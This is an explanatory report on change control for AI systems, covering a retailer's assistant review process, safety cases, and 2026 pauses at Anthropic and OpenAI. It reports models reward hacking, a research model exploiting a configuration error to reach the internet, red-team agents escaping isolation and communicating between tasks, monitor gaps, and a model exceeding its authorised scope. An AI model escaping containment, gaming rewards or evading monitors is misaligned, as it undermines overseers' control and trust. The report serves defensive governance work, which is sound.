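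By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating reinforcement learning (RL) environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that configuration errors had caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April, it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. During the freeze, it rebuilt the software and the review process, flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems, and readmitted those only after they were fixed.

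This is the best example of ordinary change control among these cases, but it had a flaw. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

Developers can also roll back training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after it saw signs of reward hacking. It returned to a copy saved before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments and continued. A developer can only do this if it saves copies often enough and notices the problem before other work depends on the newer model.

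### Pauses and restarts since August

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Work stopped | Cyber tests of unreleased models; higher-risk RL environments for several weeks | RL on models intended for release for two weeks from the summer; frontier RL and internal use of frontier models for 11 days from September |
| Main conditions for restarting | Stronger isolation, live monitoring and new rules for outside testers | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and repairs after attempted escapes |
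| Latest reported status | Most RL had resumed by 31 August, with some high-risk environments still paused | Training resumed on 1 October; OpenAI still listed GPT-6.1 Astra as held back on 18 November |

Both companies restarted work piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company assessed each workload separately and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. If its monitors report a likely violation of a critical boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the burden of proof was the opposite, and responders had to find a reason to stop.

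OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Its later *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the run's restart to 28 August.

In September, despite the new controls, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped frontier training again. This time it had teams of agents attack the environment before the restart. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found ways to escape their isolation, reach the live internet and communicate between separate tasks. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, a narrower claim than finding no route at all.

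The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers METR and Redwood also discovered several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

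OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) organizes these measures into three stages. A model begins in research, where it trains without live internet access. Employees may then use it for practical work, and outside users may eventually get access. Each move requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Isolation and monitoring matter most in the first stage, when the developer knows least about how the model behaves.

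The release gate has already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, so holding Astra back is a change of practice, at least in this case.

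### Safety cases and what should reopen them

The retailer's one-page form lists what could go wrong with a change. A safety case goes further by arguing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments and trace them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

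Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases and expects that a full version could run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, a full version would support an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, but nobody has yet shown how to calculate that limit convincingly for an advanced model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, describes safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. For now, it calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues.

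OpenAI's guidelines cover training tasks, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures such as penalising attempts to hack a test and storing records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning (RL) training, so they don't determine when employees or customers may use a model.

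IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's guidelines, explains that several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and that any of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of training should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take it seriously, but it could also discourage them from reporting a weakness late in a run.

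A safety case applies to one system in one setting, so a change to either can undermine it. Suppose a developer wants to run a hacking test and argues that it won't harm anyone outside the company. The argument might rest on three claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Changes that reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach outside systems | Failed escape attempts by a model at least as capable, in this version of the environment | A new shared service, a changed network rule, a more capable model |
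| Staff would stop it in time | A timed drill, and the monitor's results on this model | A new monitor, a model that reasons in a different style, a gap in the duty rota |
| The model is unlikely to try | Trials with the same instructions, including tasks that it can't solve | Further training, a new system prompt, longer runs, safeguards switched off |

Any actual escape, or any sign that agents are communicating when they shouldn't be, should reopen all three. The developer should also set an expiry date, because each change might look too minor to reopen the case. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

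A fault in one model can affect others because developers use models to write training data and to score other models' work. The guidelines therefore recommend keeping a way to trace every such use. If a model turns out to be misaligned, the safety cases for models trained with its output also need to be reviewed again.

### When the published frameworks require a new assessment

Large developers publish frameworks for assessing dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that these typically call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. The 2026 incidents exposed a gap in this approach, because a test environment can become dangerous between evaluations even if the model stays the same.

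OpenAI's triggers are levels of capability. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also do so during development, even if it never plans a release. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Opening a network connection for a test doesn't raise a model's capability, so it wouldn't activate a trigger of this kind. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach beyond the framework and promised to revise the framework.

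Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, relies heavily on periodic Risk Reports. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) gives the interval as three to six months, and the August report covered a model that Anthropic had developed but not released. Reporting on a schedule covers internal models that never reach a launch review, but a dangerous change made the day after a report could go months without appearing in one.

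Such a report can also show how long a gap lasted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from the August report. Anthropic deployed filters against biological-weapons requests in May 2025, but they didn't cover these contractors' chats until April 2026. An inventory that recorded which users each filter covered might have exposed the gap sooner.

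The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for safety reports to be reviewed on a schedule and after particular events. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* outlines how OpenAI applies these rules. OpenAI reconsiders the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The new integration is the closest match to a change request.

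Unreleased models are a harder case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to models deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal models that might evade oversight. A developer can add the five kinds of change listed earlier to its own triggers for threat-model checks instead of waiting to find out whether that wording covers a new experiment.

Governments may eventually say more about changes inside AI laboratories. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) recognises that risks now emerge during development and sets out the practices it considers most urgent, but it doesn't propose making them compulsory.

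### Whether to stop until the gate is met

The best argument for stopping comes from comparing OpenAI's two restarts. In July, it spent two days on repairs and resumed testing, and its agents were on the internet again within about a day. In September, it stopped for 11 days, attacked its own environment to find weaknesses, and closed several escape routes before resuming training. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had learned much in between. Still, 11 days is a modest delay, and the organisations harmed when a test goes wrong never agreed to the risk.

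Stopping a model delays work and also hinders safety researchers, who need working models to study. The failures of OpenAI's long-running model were discovered only because employees were using it. Meeting the conditions for restarting can also be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

A developer that pauses alone for a long time may fall behind a less careful rival, which could leave everyone worse off. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. It now supports an industry-wide pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. The risk of falling behind is a serious objection to halting a whole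 training programme for months, but a weak one to delaying a single hacking test while somebody checks the network.

Self-assessment is a problem whether or not work stops. The developer writes the safety case, sets the standard and decides whether it has met that standard. OpenAI's guidelines give a veto only to senior people at the company, who may be reluctant to block a run that colleagues have spent months preparing. Outsiders have less to lose by objecting, but they depend on the developer for access, as METR and Redwood did when OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. Anthropic also plans to have METR independently review its incidents, and the review will be more useful if METR can choose which records to read.

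A reasonable compromise is to stop the affected work automatically when a model crosses a boundary and let unrelated work continue. Somebody who doesn't need the results should approve the restart, after seeing evidence from attempts to break the repaired environment. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to keep its cyber tests switched off on 6 July until a team had attacked the rebuilt package service. The team might still have missed the flaw that the agents found two days later.

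## Deciding without a standing meeting

The refund tool, the newer model and the reviews feed each took several people's time, and the risks justified it. But suppose the retailer makes about 40 changes to the assistant in a normal month, most of them small. A traditional company would send them all to a change advisory board that meets every fortnight. Research suggests that such boards slow work down without clearly preventing failures, although little of it covers attacks.

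### How approval boards perform

The 2019 State of DevOps Report from DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, draws on a survey of people who work in the field. It found that teams delivered software less effectively when a board or a senior manager outside the team had to approve their changes, and it found no evidence that more formal outside review was linked to fewer failed changes. DORA's explanation, which the survey data supported, is that a slow process leads teams to release less often and in larger batches, which are more likely to fail.

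A survey like this can show that boards and poor delivery occur together, but not that the boards cause it. DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, which could produce much the same pattern even if boards did no harm. DORA's summary also omits the sample size and the size of the differences.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a similar result from the research firm's own work. Sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, did not correlate with better availability, better business results or fewer failed changes. Effective change management did correlate strongly with better availability. Forrester also warns against using DORA's work to argue for abolishing change control, because that work compares central with local approval and assumes that some process exists.

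The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, collected operational figures from the records of 23 financial firms, covering more than a million technology changes in 2019.

| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

Boards were one of the main controls on major changes. They approved over 90 per cent of the changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA suggests that many boards do more to stop changes from interfering with each other than to check whether each change is safe.

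### What the figures leave open

The FCA defines a major change as one with high risk or high impact, so major changes can be expected to fail more often. The gap between 3.8 and 1.6 per cent therefore doesn't show that boards make changes worse. Judging the boards would require knowing how often the same changes would have failed without them, which the review didn't measure.

The approval rate is also ambiguous. Suppose teams prepare 100 requests for a board. They withdraw 15 because they don't have test results the board's secretary asks for, and the board refuses five of the remaining 85. The board has approved 94 per cent of the requests it reviewed, but the process stopped 20 of the original 100. Teams may also prepare more carefully because they know a board will question them. The boards that rejected nothing in a year are harder to defend, though even they may have asked for improvements.

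One of the FCA's findings supports formal governance. Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from change than firms with newer arrangements. Experience may explain this, or a run of failures may have led some firms to replace their arrangements.

Like DORA's data, the FCA's data support smaller and more frequent releases. But firms that described more of their work as DevOps, where the people who build software also help run it, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA considered the sample too small to be conclusive.

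A bigger limitation for AI systems is that these studies measure reliability. The FCA counts an incident mainly when a service stops or gets worse. The postmark-mcp package copied customers' e-mails to a stranger without interrupting any service, so a firm that installed it might have recorded a successful change. None of the studies tested whether boards notice a tool with too much power or a data source that strangers can write to.

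The evidence is good enough to stop sending every change to a meeting, but much too weak to justify letting people approve their own changes.

### From request to decision

The retailer replaces the board with four steps. Most requests stop at the second.

1. **Software checks the request.** It compares the proposed change with the inventory, lists the parts that will differ and runs the tests for those parts. It returns any request that has no owner or is missing evidence. It can also help with the sorting rule, for example by detecting that a tool's list of permitted actions has grown.
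2. **Pre-approved changes go straight to release.** The software confirms that the change is within the written limits and files a record.
3. **One named reviewer decides the ordinary cases.** The record names a person because a request in a shared inbox can sit there while everyone assumes that somebody else is dealing with it. The reviewer understands the part that is changing and did not request or build the change. They can approve it, add conditions, refuse it or pass it to joint review.
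4. **Joint reviewers begin in writing.** Each of the three reviewers records a decision before reading the others'. They meet only if they can't resolve a disagreement in writing, or if somebody has to accept a serious risk. For the refund tool, finance had to accept a possible loss of £500 a day, which was worth a conversation.

Some regulated companies believe they need a board because nobody may approve their own change. DORA points out that review by a colleague meets this requirement if the company records the approval. DORA would still keep the board for work that doesn't involve approving individual changes, such as coordinating teams, improving the process and weighing a quick release against a business risk.

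A single reviewer has two working days to decide, and joint reviewers have five. If a reviewer misses the deadline, the change stays blocked and the software passes the request to that reviewer's deputy, who has one more day. If the deputy doesn't decide either, the request goes to the assistant's owner, who must decide by the end of the next working day or name someone who will.

A reviewer's silence should never count as approval, because a requester could then get a weak proposal through by filing it in the week before Christmas, when nobody has time to read it. It shouldn't count as refusal either, because people who never get an answer soon start making changes without asking.

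Delaying a decision can occasionally cause harm. If a supplier retires a model before the reviewers have approved its replacement, the assistant stops working. The retailer therefore specifies in the request that, as a fallback, staff will answer tickets by hand until the reviewers decide. This costs money, but it removes the temptation to approve an untested model just before the old one is retired.

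### Removing access at once, adding it in an emergency

Reducing what the assistant can do should not require prior approval. The duty engineer can disconnect a tool, revoke a credential, lower a spending limit or cut off a data source, then file the record within one working day. Waiting for approval could let an attack continue, while a mistaken shutdown means that staff handle refunds by hand for a morning.

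This freedom applies only to removing access. Switching off the link filter removes a protection and leaves the assistant less restricted, so it needs approval. Restoring access after a shutdown also needs approval, since it can go wrong, as OpenAI's July restart did.

Emergency additions need more care. Suppose the order database fails on a Saturday and an engineer wants to connect the assistant to a backup copy so staff can keep answering customers. The engineer asks one other person on duty to agree, connects the copy with read-only access, turns off automatic refunds and sets the connection to expire at 5 p.m. on Monday. A reviewer examines the change on Monday morning and finds the backup includes old addresses that the live system hides. If the database still isn't working, the reviewer can extend the connection with those fields removed.

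The expiry time is the most useful part of this arrangement. People are tired after dealing with an emergency, and a temporary connection that works well can easily become permanent.

In the FCA's sample, emergency changes caused new incidents slightly less often than changes in general, but the FCA notes that an incident was often already open when staff made the change, which could have hidden some failures. Emergency changes made up between 3 and 5 per cent of changes overall and almost 20 per cent at some firms. A share that high may mean that staff use the emergency label to avoid review, though the FCA also linked frequent emergency changes to old technology. DORA advises making the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency, which would remove most of the temptation to misuse the label.

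### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Medical regulators had to solve a similar problem. A manufacturer may want to retrain a device's AI model every few months, but a significant change to an authorised device can require a new application. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit an optional predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how the agency applies this to devices that use AI.

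In slides presented in January 2025, the FDA described three parts. The middle column below summarises each part, and the last column adapts it for spelling corrections in the retailer's system prompt.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA wants in it | The retailer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test | Replace a word that isn't in the dictionary with one that is. Leave numbers, tool names and everything about refunds alone. |
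| Modification protocol | Methods for making, testing and releasing each change, with acceptance criteria set beforehand | Run 300 planted attacks and 100 tickets that call for a refusal. Release only if no attack succeeds and the assistant refuses at least 98 of the 100 refunds. |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination | One correction should do little. A reviewer rereads the whole prompt after every ten. |

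The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan lets the manufacturer make detection faster, provided that accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. The manufacturer retrains the model, makes image processing 20 per cent faster and shows that performance is statistically equivalent to the original. It has to document the change but doesn't need to submit a new application. To use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it must apply again, because the plan doesn't mention the dose.

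"Statistically equivalent" is a demanding standard because a manufacturer normally has to show that any difference is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand, rather than just fail to find a difference.

Under the sorting rule, even a corrected comma goes to a reviewer because it voids the old test results. The retailer's plan for spelling corrections addresses this weakness by replacing the old results with new ones before release, so the retailer can add this type of edit to its pre-approved list. The limits have to be strict, because changing "£20" to "£200" adds only one character, and deleting the word "not" could turn a ban into an instruction.

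An authorised plan applies only to the device version that the FDA reviewed it with, and changing the plan generally requires a new application. The retailer should copy both rules. A model upgrade would then suspend every pre-approval that relied on tests of the old model, and nobody could use an approval route to raise the written limit that controls it.

Like safety cases, approvals should have an expiry date. The retailer sets six months for pre-approved types and a year for joint approvals, and warns each owner a month ahead. It also decides in advance what happens if nobody renews. When the refund tool's approval expires, the wrapper again requires an employee to confirm every payment. Customers still get their refunds, and the extra work gives the owner a reason to arrange the review.

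### The cost of forty changes

The case for the new process depends partly on how much time it saves. If a board of five people spends 15 minutes on each of the month's 40 changes, it uses 50 person-hours. If the board meets fortnightly, it has to review about 20 changes per meeting, which takes five hours. Few boards would sit that long, so later requests either get less attention or wait for another meeting. If requests arrive evenly, they wait an average of seven days for the next meeting.

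Suppose 28 of the 40 changes are pre-approved, nine go to one reviewer for 30 minutes, and three go to joint review. To be cautious, assume all three joint reviews need a 45-minute meeting of five people: the three reviewers, the requester and the engineer making the change.

| Process | Changes | People | Minutes per change | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board reviews everything | 40 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
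| New process: pre-approved | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New process: one reviewer | 9 | 1 | 30 | 4.5 |
| New process: joint review | 3 | 5 | 45 | 11.25 |
| New process: total review time | 40 | | | 15.75 |

Somebody also has to maintain the automated checks and the list of pre-approved change types. If that takes eight hours a month, and an auditor spends 20 minutes on each of six pre-approved changes to confirm they were routed correctly, the total rises to 25.75 hours. The retailer still saves about 24 hours a month. If building the checks takes 80 hours, the retailer recovers that time in a little over three months.

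Most of this saving comes from exempting the 28 routine changes. A board that also exempted them would spend only 15 hours on the remaining 12, slightly less than the new process. But the new process gives the retailer a shorter wait than that board would, and it uses time better by giving the riskiest changes 45 minutes instead of 15.

But forty-five minutes may be too short. *ThreatForest* (2026), a paper on software that generates threat models, reports that a typical manual session takes several people 90 to 120 minutes. Those sessions may cover more than one change, but two-hour joint reviews would bring the retailer's monthly total to 44.5 hours. If requesters also spend an hour on each of 12 change threat models, which the old board didn't require, the total rises to 56.5 hours, more than the board used. The shorter wait is therefore a more dependable benefit than the hours saved.

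The audit can also miss errors. If two of the 28 pre-approved changes should have gone to a reviewer, a random sample of six has only a 39 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Over three months with the same error rate, that chance rises to 77 per cent. Random sampling is good at finding a rule that keeps misrouting changes, but it will probably miss a single mistake, so the auditor could check every pre-approved change to a tool and sample the rest.

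### Threat models drafted by language models

Filling in 12 forms a month is tedious, so requesters will probably ask a language model to draft them. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) report some of the most encouraging results for this in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They tested their own GPT-5-based tool on a practice banking application with 63 known vulnerabilities. They gave the tool diagrams and descriptions but not the list of vulnerabilities. An expert then counted how many of the vulnerabilities were covered by the threats the tool identified.

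The tool covered 46 of the 63 when given only a data-flow diagram. Adding project documents raised this to 54, and adding still more lowered it to 52. Merging the results of those two set-ups gave 58. Microsoft's conventional threat-modelling tool covered 35 and missed all ten vulnerabilities in the application's AI customer support, while the best GPT-5 set-ups found all ten.

These results favour the language model in two ways. Adamov and colleagues didn't count false threats against either tool, so a longer list could only help. They also evaluated their own tool on two applications, though they renamed both to make it harder for GPT-5 to recognise them from its training data.

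Comparisons with human experts have been less favorable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts. The tools performed poorly overall and did worst on the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models worked quickly and proposed some plausible threats that weren't on the list, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of an expert's.

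A model can also score highly with vague answers. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on threat modelling for 100 designs for systems on Amazon's cloud. The best models matched more than 95 per cent of the experts' STRIDE entries but less than half of those from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of specific attack techniques. STRIDE has only six categories, and the measure didn't penalise wrong answers, so a model that listed all six every time would have scored full marks on STRIDE.

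Language models also tend to miss what a threat can lead to. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), almost every model classified eavesdropping on a mobile network only as information disclosure. The connection also lacked protection against tampering, so an attacker could then have altered messages or impersonated someone. A model with the same weakness might list a false review as misinformation without considering that it could trigger a refund.

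False threats are a separate problem. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight small models on six threats to mobile networks. Some models invented content, used categories that don't exist or gave explanations that contradicted their own labels. Extra training on security or telecoms material didn't reliably help. Larger models generally did better, but not well enough to rely on. These results are weak evidence about the most capable models, which are far larger than those tested.

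Inexperienced people may struggle to reject a false threat. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), an early pilot with 41 participants, groups with access to a language model reported more threats that weren't real. All 21 people who received a model's advice took its first answer. Only two of them had any hands-on security experience, which could also explain the errors. The security experts who evaluated *Auspex* (2025), a threat-modelling assistant, mostly agreed that it improved the work when they used it alongside their own expertise.

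Other threats are true but useless. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues found output that repeated common security advice in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*. One tool listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although it is a control. They propose that a useful description should identify the design flaw and a remedy, explain why the threat matters, and fit the particular system. For the reviews feed, "Attackers may use prompt injection" doesn't meet these criteria. The fake refund page described on the feed's original form comes much closer to meeting them.

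Adam Shostack worries most about how reviewers will react to AI-written threat models. In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, published by Shostack + Friends, he argues that the text sounds confident and is tedious to read, so a bored reader is inclined to believe it. In 2026, he judged a threat model from a newer system to be bad but just credible enough to convince a non-expert, though this is one expert's opinion of one example. He also accepts that an AI draft might be better than no threat model, or than one written by someone with no training.

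Most of these studies used models that are at least a year old, so current ones may find more threats. The retailer can use them without relying on them:

- The requester writes two or three bad outcomes before asking a model for more. Otherwise the model's list will shape what the requester thinks of.
- The model may add up to five threats, each with the steps that lead to it. Thirty threats at two minutes each would take an hour to read, twice the time the reviewer has.
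- The requester deletes anything that doesn't apply and signs the form as their own work.
- The drafting model can't approve a change or choose its route. It may have read a tool description or a document written by an attacker, who could have included an instruction to describe the tool as harmless.

The reviewer still looks for threats before reading the form, whoever or whatever drafted it.

### Measures that reveal empty approval

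A review process can produce a complete set of signed forms that nobody has read. Five measures help show whether review has any effect.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time for each route | Requests often pass their deadline, or long forms get approval within a minute | Fast approval is fine if the change is simple |
| Share of requests altered by review, including refusals and added conditions | Almost none over several months | Reviewers may ask for trivial edits to look useful, and good requests may need no changes |
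| Misrouted changes found by the audit | The same type keeps taking the wrong route | A small sample can miss isolated errors |
| Expired approvals for tools, data sources and models that are still running | Any that nobody noticed | Owners may renew everything without reading it |
| Incidents traced to approved changes | The form missed an obvious threat, or nobody maintained a promised control | Few incidents may mean poor detection |

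Waiting time should be reported separately for each route. If 28 changes take a minute and three take a month, the combined median is one minute, which hides the month-long waits.

The share of requests altered by review is the most direct test, but it takes time to become informative. The retailer reviews about 12 changes a month. If review alters none of them in the first month, the true alteration rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, by the same 95 per cent calculation that the retailer used for planted attacks. After six months and 72 requests without an alteration, the upper bound falls to about 4 per cent. By then the retailer should either give the reviewers more time and information or accept that these changes don't need review.

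The retailer should weight incidents by severity. In the FCA's data, change activity was behind 7.4 per cent of customer-facing incidents but 24 per cent of those that firms rated high severity. For each incident, the retailer finds the change record and checks whether the form listed the threat that caused it. If it did, the control failed and its owner has to explain why; otherwise, the reviewers add the missing threat to their checklist. A target of zero incidents would be a mistake because it would give staff a reason to hide them, and Forrester warns that pursuing zero failed changes in isolation can be destructive.

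The retailer can also test its reviewers directly. Once a quarter, the security team files a request with a deliberate flaw, such as a "look-up" tool whose server can also pay refunds, and sets the software to block its release. If the reviewer approves the request, the team finds out why. The reviewer may have had 20 requests that day, or the form may have had no field for the server's full list of functions.
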